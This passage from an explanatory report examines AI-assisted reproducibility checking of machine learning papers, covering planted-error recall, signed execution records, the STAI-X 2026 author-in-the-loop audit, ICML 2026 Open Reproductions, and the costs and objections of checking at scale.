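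The 99% recall applies to papers with a single planted error. Recall fell when a paper contained several, and the checkers' confidence was too unreliable to use for deciding which papers a person could skip. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision on an older configuration, Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it, so the 99% has no matching precision figure. Recall alone can't show whether a checker is useful, because a program that flagged every sentence would find every error.

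Precision is harder to measure because the original papers may contain mistakes of their own. If a checker reports something that nobody planted, an expert has to decide whether it is a real mistake. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in ten papers, therefore measured only recall. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured precision and recall on separate papers. For precision, its authors reviewed 316 potential mistakes that their checker had flagged in 60 published papers. For recall, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers they had helped write.

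Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. If someone changes 91.2% to 94.2% in the tomato paper's abstract, the abstract no longer agrees with the results table. A natural error, such as data leakage between the training and test photographs, affects every number consistently. Authors and reviewers have also often caught the obvious natural errors before a paper is published.

In Baumgärtner and Gurevych's study of discrepancies between papers and code, GPT-5 did much better on artificial discrepancies than any model did on real ones, though GPT-5 had created the artificial ones itself. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* suggests weighting each kind of planted error by how often it occurs in a random sample of papers. This would give a more realistic average, but it wouldn't make artificial errors as subtle as natural ones.

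### Making authors' own runs checkable

A published number raises the same question as an agent's report, because usually only the authors saw the run that produced it. Three proposals would let others check that run without repeating it:

| Evidence | What it can show | What someone could still forge | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment logs | The reported number fits a detailed record of training and testing | The whole log | Little for authors, who usually keep logs anyway |
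| Result files with evaluation code | The reported metric follows from the saved predictions | The predictions | 5 to 60 minutes of a reviewer's time per script |
| Signed record of execution | A recorded program printed the number, and nobody has changed the record since | The work behind the number | One extra command for authors, and a trusted signing service |

The first two come from Hicsonmez and colleagues. Authors would submit logs for every experiment that supports a claim, including curves of accuracy during training. Reviewers would then mark the logs as consistent, inconclusive or inconsistent with the paper. This would catch a copying error or a final accuracy that the curve never reached. Authors could still edit the logs or have a program invent them, so Hicsonmez and colleagues overstate the case when they write that logs ensure that real training and evaluation lie behind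 the numbers.

Under the second proposal, authors would submit the model's predictions and a short notebook that calculates the metric. A reviewer of the tomato paper would run the notebook to check whether 912 of the 1,000 predictions were correct. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, a short script took about 5 minutes to check, and a longer one with a custom metric took 45 minutes to an hour. The check finds honest mistakes in calculating or reporting a metric. It is weak against fraud because anyone with the correct labels could copy them, change 88 and submit a file with 91.2% accuracy.

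Keita and Homan propose the third kind of evidence in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*. Their program, K-Veritas, starts the researchers' experiment and records what it prints, which code it uses and how heavily it uses the processors. K-Veritas then computes a hash of the record, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. A separate service, which never receives the data, signs the hash with a secret key that the researchers never have. Anyone can later confirm that the record is unchanged.

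The signature protects the record, but it can't guarantee that the experiment was real. A script could keep a graphics processor busy for two hours and then print an invented accuracy. Authors who control the operating system could also feed K-Veritas false measurements, and someone who stole the signing key could approve anything. Keita and Homan accept these limits but argue that the system still makes fraud harder, since without it inventing a result takes only a text editor. Very short runs leave little to check. One public record covers an evaluation that lasted 1.8 seconds, and K-Veritas marks its processor data as insufficient to judge.

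A signed record can also be genuine but misleading. Suppose the tomato program averages 90.3% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of 20 runs will then average about 91.2%, and the authors could publish only that run's signed record. K-Veritas registers every run when it ends, including failed ones, so readers can see that there were 20, but it can't count runs made without it.

Authors would only need to add a short prefix to the command they already use. Conferences would have more to do, because an independent party would have to store the records, protect the key and audit the service. Keita and Homan expect it to be three to eight years before conferences could require signed records from everyone.

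None of the three proposals would reveal data leakage, because the log, the predictions and the signature would all be genuine.

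## Using automated checks at conferences and journals

A conference that runs automated checks has to decide whether to check every submission or only accepted papers, and whether to treat the findings as advice or make publication depend on them. It also has to set rules for who sees the findings, how authors can respond and who makes the final decision.

### When to check and what follows

Checking at submission lets the findings influence acceptance, but there are far more papers to check. ICML 2026 received 23,918 submissions, according to 机器之心's Chinese news report *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026). Checking only accepted papers takes less work and still leaves time for corrections. USENIX scheduled one round of artifact decisions for its networking conference NSDI on October 14, 2025, 13 days before the final papers were due.

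The NeurIPS 2024 assistant only gave advice, and only to authors. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that reviewers check the logs and metrics. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, would then justify a final rating, and the conference would publish it with the paper. STAI-X 2026 went further and published a paper only once its authors had dealt with every issue.

| Check | When | Consequence | Who sees the findings | Who decides |
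|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2024 assistant | Before submission | None | Authors | Authors |
| Proposal by Hicsonmez and colleagues | During review | Counts towards acceptance | Everyone, after publication | Reviewers and chairs |
| STAI-X 2026 | Between acceptance and publication | Open issues block publication | Authors and reviewers | Human reviewers |
| ICML 2026 Open Reproductions | After acceptance | None at the conference | Everyone | Automated judge; organizers recheck claimed falsifications |

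### Human artifact evaluation and badges

For years, some conferences have run artifact evaluation, in which a committee tests the artifacts that authors submit and awards badges. Baek and Pradel estimate that this takes eight to ten hours per artifact, which is why committees check only some papers, and only once. Their agent Artisan took 48 minutes and cost $0.45 on average, but for a single table rather than a whole artifact.

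A 2020 study by Hermann and co-authors, cited in *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026), found that human reviewers had no explicit standard for what to accept, so decisions also varied between reviewers, conferences and years.

Evaluation is often voluntary, as ACM CAIS's *Artifact Evaluation* states for that 2026 conference on AI agents. A missing badge may therefore only mean that the authors didn't apply. Schemes also differ in what they check:

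| Scheme | What the checker does | What the paper gets |
|---|---|---|
| ACM venues | A committee tries the artifacts and, for the highest badges, obtains the main results | Badges |
| *IEEE Access*, a journal | Staff review the authors' evidence that the code runs and gives the described output | "Code Reviewed" badge |
| CODECHECK | An independent person reruns the computations | A certificate, sometimes with a comparison of figures |
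| ICPR, a conference on pattern recognition | Special reviewers assess accepted papers by their own criteria | A badge |

*Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) cites a study which found that evaluated papers were not generally more visible, but that artifacts with ACM's availability badge tended to stay online longer.

Some journals have reproducibility reviewers who work directly with authors. The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* asks authors which tables and figures their code reproduces and what limits access to the data. Its reviewers then contact them about any problems. STAI-X combined this kind of exchange with an agent.

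### The audit at STAI-X 2026

Yukun Dong, Linjun Zhang and Tian Zheng describe the audit in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*. It covered 36 accepted papers with 133 tables and figures of experimental results. Authors filled in one checklist row for each result. For the tomato paper, a row could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Place in the paper | Table 2 |
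| Script | `evaluate.py` |
| Command | `python evaluate.py --split test` |
| Result and tolerance | 91.2% accuracy, within 0.5 points |
| Expected output and runtime | One accuracy figure after five minutes |
| Data | All photographs included |
| Reproducible? | Partial: tests the trained model but doesn't train it |
| Computing and stability | Training takes six hours |

The row amounts to a match target that the authors set themselves. The audit then had five steps:

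1. An agent based on GPT-5.5 spent up to 30 minutes on each result. It recorded whether the code produced new output, what went wrong and whether the output matched the paper. People compared the figures.
2. A second agent checked these records and decided whether the authors needed to do anything.
3. A human reviewer approved each request before it went to the authors, in a private GitHub repository.
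4. The authors replied, revised their code or did both.
5. An agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol checked the response and recommended closing the issue or keeping it open. A person made the decision.

The second step matters because a failed check isn't always the authors' fault. In one case, a demonstration covered only one city, but the authors had said so, so the agent requested nothing. In another, the experiment couldn't finish in time because it needed five hours, but the agent found that core code was missing and requested it.

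Dong and colleagues illustrate the exchange with an invented example. A paper reports errors of 0.80 and 0.60 for two models, but the code prints 0.64 and 0.36. The authors reply that the script omitted the square root. After they correct it, the agent gets √0.64 = 0.80 and √0.36 = 0.60, and a reviewer closes the issue.

### What the audit found

In the table below, a check counts as successful if the code produced new output, even from a smaller experiment:

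| | No action by authors | Action by authors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed checks | 68 | 17 | 85 |
| Successful checks | 45 | 3 | 48 |
| Total | 113 | 20 | 133 |

If the conference had simply sent every failed check to the authors, 80% of its requests would have been unnecessary by the agent's judgment. It would also have missed three results where the code ran but the output was incomplete or didn't match.

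The human reviewers published 20 issues about ten papers. The agent had proposed the same number, so the reviewers seem to have rejected none. Fourteen of the issues were about missing code, and nine of those were in a single paper. All ten teams updated their code, and two also revised their papers.

All 20 issues were eventually closed:

| What led to closure | Issues |
|---|---|
| The agent ran the code successfully | 9 |
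| The agent confirmed that missing code was now there | 6 |
| A reviewer overruled the agent, which wanted to keep the issue open | 2 |
| The authors explained further and a reviewer checked | 3 |

In one of the two overruled cases, the agent had reported a missing calculation that was elsewhere in the code. In the six cases of missing code, the agent never fully reproduced the result. A closed issue therefore means only that the authors dealt with the complaint to a reviewer's satisfaction, and the published number may still be wrong.

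The audit led authors to fix real problems before publication, but nobody measured how many others it missed. Limits on time and computing restricted the check for about half of the results.

### Complete and blank checklists

Dong and colleagues also tested how much the authors' answers influence the agent. They repeated the first audit on the ten papers that had received issues, three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones. The table shows for how many of the 39 results the agent wanted the authors to act:

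| Repeat | Completed checklist | Blank checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 28 |
| 2 | 25 | 29 |
| 3 | 21 | 27 |

Over the three repeats, the rate was 58% with the authors' answers and 72% without them. The answers could have prevented unnecessary requests or led the agent to overlook real problems, and there is evidence of both. In one checklist, the authors warned that part of an experiment takes six to ten hours, so the agent skipped that part without blaming them. Another checklist included an instruction to build a table from saved results, and the agent did so in all three repeats. When the checklist was blank, one agent went back to the original data and found that the code used a different threshold from the paper's.

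Checklist answers can also create work for authors. One team promised a script but didn't include it, and the agent with the checklist requested it in all three repeats. An agent without the checklist noticed that the script was missing but considered it optional.

Nobody established which requests were justified, so the comparison can't show which version of the audit was more accurate. A conference could run both versions, which would take roughly twice the computation, and have a person look at the differences.

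### MLSys and ICML in 2026

MLSys 2026, a conference on machine learning systems, used a similar exchange. According to Dong and colleagues, its agent reported problems, authors fixed or explained them, and the agent checked again. For some papers, the agent read the authors' training logs instead of repeating the training.

The website AlphaXiv and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, invited anyone with a coding agent to reproduce accepted ICML papers in a public competition called ICML 2026 Open Reproductions. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) gives the dates as July 15 to August 2 and lists $4,000 in computing credits as prizes, including $500 for the best falsification or negative result.

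Participants published logbooks of their attempts, which an automated judge checked. Hugging Face's instructions for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required them to write a page for each major claim and publish all scripts and logs. Agents had to attempt a reproduction even if the authors had released nothing, and label any scaled-down experiment "toy".

The competition drew 1,221 participants, who produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports these outcomes:

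| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 (12%) |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different teams | 242 (11%) |

These percentages aren't a reproduction rate for ICML, because participants chose which papers to check. Papers also averaged about three logbooks each, which gave them several chances to have a claim verified or contested.

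The logbooks also varied in quality. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena examined a paper on handling long texts by giving a Claude model ten unrelated mathematics problems, and expected two points for it. Another entry, *Falsification logbook*, declared all six claims of a paper false without running any model. For example, it used the paper's own figures to recalculate a reported 45% drop as 35%. Such arithmetic takes seconds, but someone still has to confirm that it uses the intended numbers.

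Participants in the competition found real errors: a flawed theorem about robustness, a mismatch between a paper's theory and its code, and an evaluation distorted by the filler added to make short texts as long as the others.

Other accusations were wrong. Salunkhe and colleagues note that the organizers rechecked every claimed falsification and withdrew the one that compared running times in different units. If a paper reports 40 milliseconds and the new program prints 0.04 seconds, a checker that ignores units will report a thousandfold difference even though the results are identical.

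A stricter test covered the 168 papers that ICML selected for talks. SAI, a team co-founded by the University of Chicago's Chenhao Tan, completed checks on 105 of them. Only eight had more than 80% of their claims reproduced, 机器之心 reports, and the median share was 28% to 30%. Much of the shortfall came from incomplete checks, since the median rose to between 42% and 50% when SAI left out experiments that it hadn't run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for.

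Some problems were clearly in the papers, though. One paper claimed to train only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but its released model had 6.31% of them trained.

### What checking costs

Li and colleagues paid $1.26 per run for GPT-5.5. At that price, a static audit of all 5,355 papers accepted at ICLR 2026 would cost about $6,700.

Running experiments costs much more. Salunkhe and colleagues capped each paper at 96 hours on an H100 processor, priced at $2 an hour, so an attempt could cost up to $192 in computing. Most papers need less, and the average RECLAIM target needs about $23.

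Human time may be the larger expense. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used their agent AuditOwl to inspect 100 randomly chosen papers. It raised 609 flags on the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve, or seven per paper. At the same rate, ICLR would get about 32,600 flags. If a person needs five minutes for each, which is only a guess, reviewing them would take about 2,700 hours. Reviewing only the flags that AuditOwl rates as medium or high severity would take about 1,700 hours.

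| Check | Per paper | All 5,355 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Static audit with GPT-5.5 | $1.26 | $6,700 |
| Computing for one small result, on average | $23 | $124,000 |
| Computing for one small result, at the cap | $192 | $1.03 million |
| Human review of flags, at five minutes each | 35 minutes, if there is code | 2,700 hours |
| Human artifact evaluation | 8–10 hours | 43,000–54,000 hours |

The computing figures exclude the cost of the language model and cover only one inexpensive result per paper. SAI estimated that rerunning a whole paper at Google Cloud's public prices would cost a median of $8,900. The estimate was above $100,000 for 17 of the 105 papers, and nearly $2.2 million for one of them. The total for all 105 would therefore be at least $4 million, so a conference can't routinely rerun everything.

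### Objections and replies

A false finding can damage an author's reputation, and even an accurate checker will produce some. Iversen and colleagues report that eleven researchers reviewed 120 of AuditOwl's flags and judged 1.7% incorrect. At that rate, about 550 of ICLR's 32,600 flags would be wrong. STAI-X limited the harm by having a person approve each request and keeping the exchange private. The ICML logbooks were public, so a wrong accusation could spread before anyone withdrew it.

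Unequal access to computing is harder to solve. A conference with a 30-minute limit can test a small experiment properly but not one that took a week on a large cluster. In the ICML competition, all 750 grants of computing credits were gone by the third day. Conferences can reduce the unfairness by recording "not checked" separately from "not reproduced", and by accepting training logs for large experiments, as MLSys did. But logs are weaker evidence, so papers that only rich laboratories can repeat would still get the weakest checks.

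Checks can also put authors who share their code at a disadvantage, because an agent has little to criticize in a paper without code. Some venues, such as the database conference VLDB, deal with this by requiring code. Hicsonmez and colleagues would instead display missing evidence as "unavailable" and require authors to justify the omission.

Companies often have legal or commercial reasons to keep code confidential. Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that if a paper contains enough detail for others to rebuild the method, secrecy gains the company only a little time, and if it doesn't, the paper has little scientific value. The second claim goes too far, since a result can be valuable before anyone outside the company can repeat it. Their practical suggestions are more useful. Companies could share logs with reviewers, since logs seldom reveal secrets and reviewers already have to keep submissions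 confidential. An independent server could also run private code and report the result, but they think this would be too expensive for now. Signed execution records are another option.

If a good report helps a paper get published, authors will write for the checker. Rewritten justifications already raised scores from the NeurIPS 2024 assistant, and the STAI-X agent sometimes checked only the places the checklist cited. Auditing a random sample of papers by giving the agent blank checklists would make it riskier for authors to steer it away from a problem.

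Chris Drummond, whom Hicsonmez and colleagues cite, argues that reproducibility isn't essential to science and that requiring code would reduce acceptance to narrow technical criteria. This is a good reason not to let a score decide acceptance, but it isn't an objection to telling reviewers that a script is missing.

### Checking after publication

Conference organizers have to check papers by a deadline, while outsiders can test a published paper for years. Organizers also have too many papers to handle alone. IFP, a US think tank that wants AI to reproduce research on a large scale, estimates that researchers worldwide publish three million papers a year. Many Labs, a manual project in psychology, replicated fewer than 30 studies over several years.

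Machine learning conferences have invited reproducibility work since 2018, when ICLR held a reproducibility challenge. This grew into the annual Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. NeurIPS has made it an official track in 2026 as an experiment. Accepted reproducibility papers appear alongside those from other tracks, but only at the Sydney site. The track gives researchers a publication at a leading conference for work that otherwise earns little credit.

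*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) proposes a separate track for papers that challenge earlier research. It argues that conferences have no robust way to correct published mistakes, and includes a sample critique of a paper selected for a talk at ICLR 2025.

López-Moreno and colleagues propose attaching the outcome of a reproducibility check to the original article. Any independent group could submit a report listing the claims it checked, its results and its code. If the report passed peer review, the article would get one of two badges, depending on whether the group had used the authors' code or written its own. Having an agent translate the authors' code into another language would not count as writing new code. Each article could have at most two badges, to encourage people to check papers that nobody has verified yet.

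They want journals and proceedings to keep these records because outside platforms can disappear. When Papers with Code closed, many links between papers and independent implementations were lost.

The proposal gives no badge for partial reproductions, and readers can't tell whether an article without a badge failed several reproduction attempts or was never tested. Also publishing reports of failed and partial reproductions would solve this, provided that the authors could reply and someone had checked the units.
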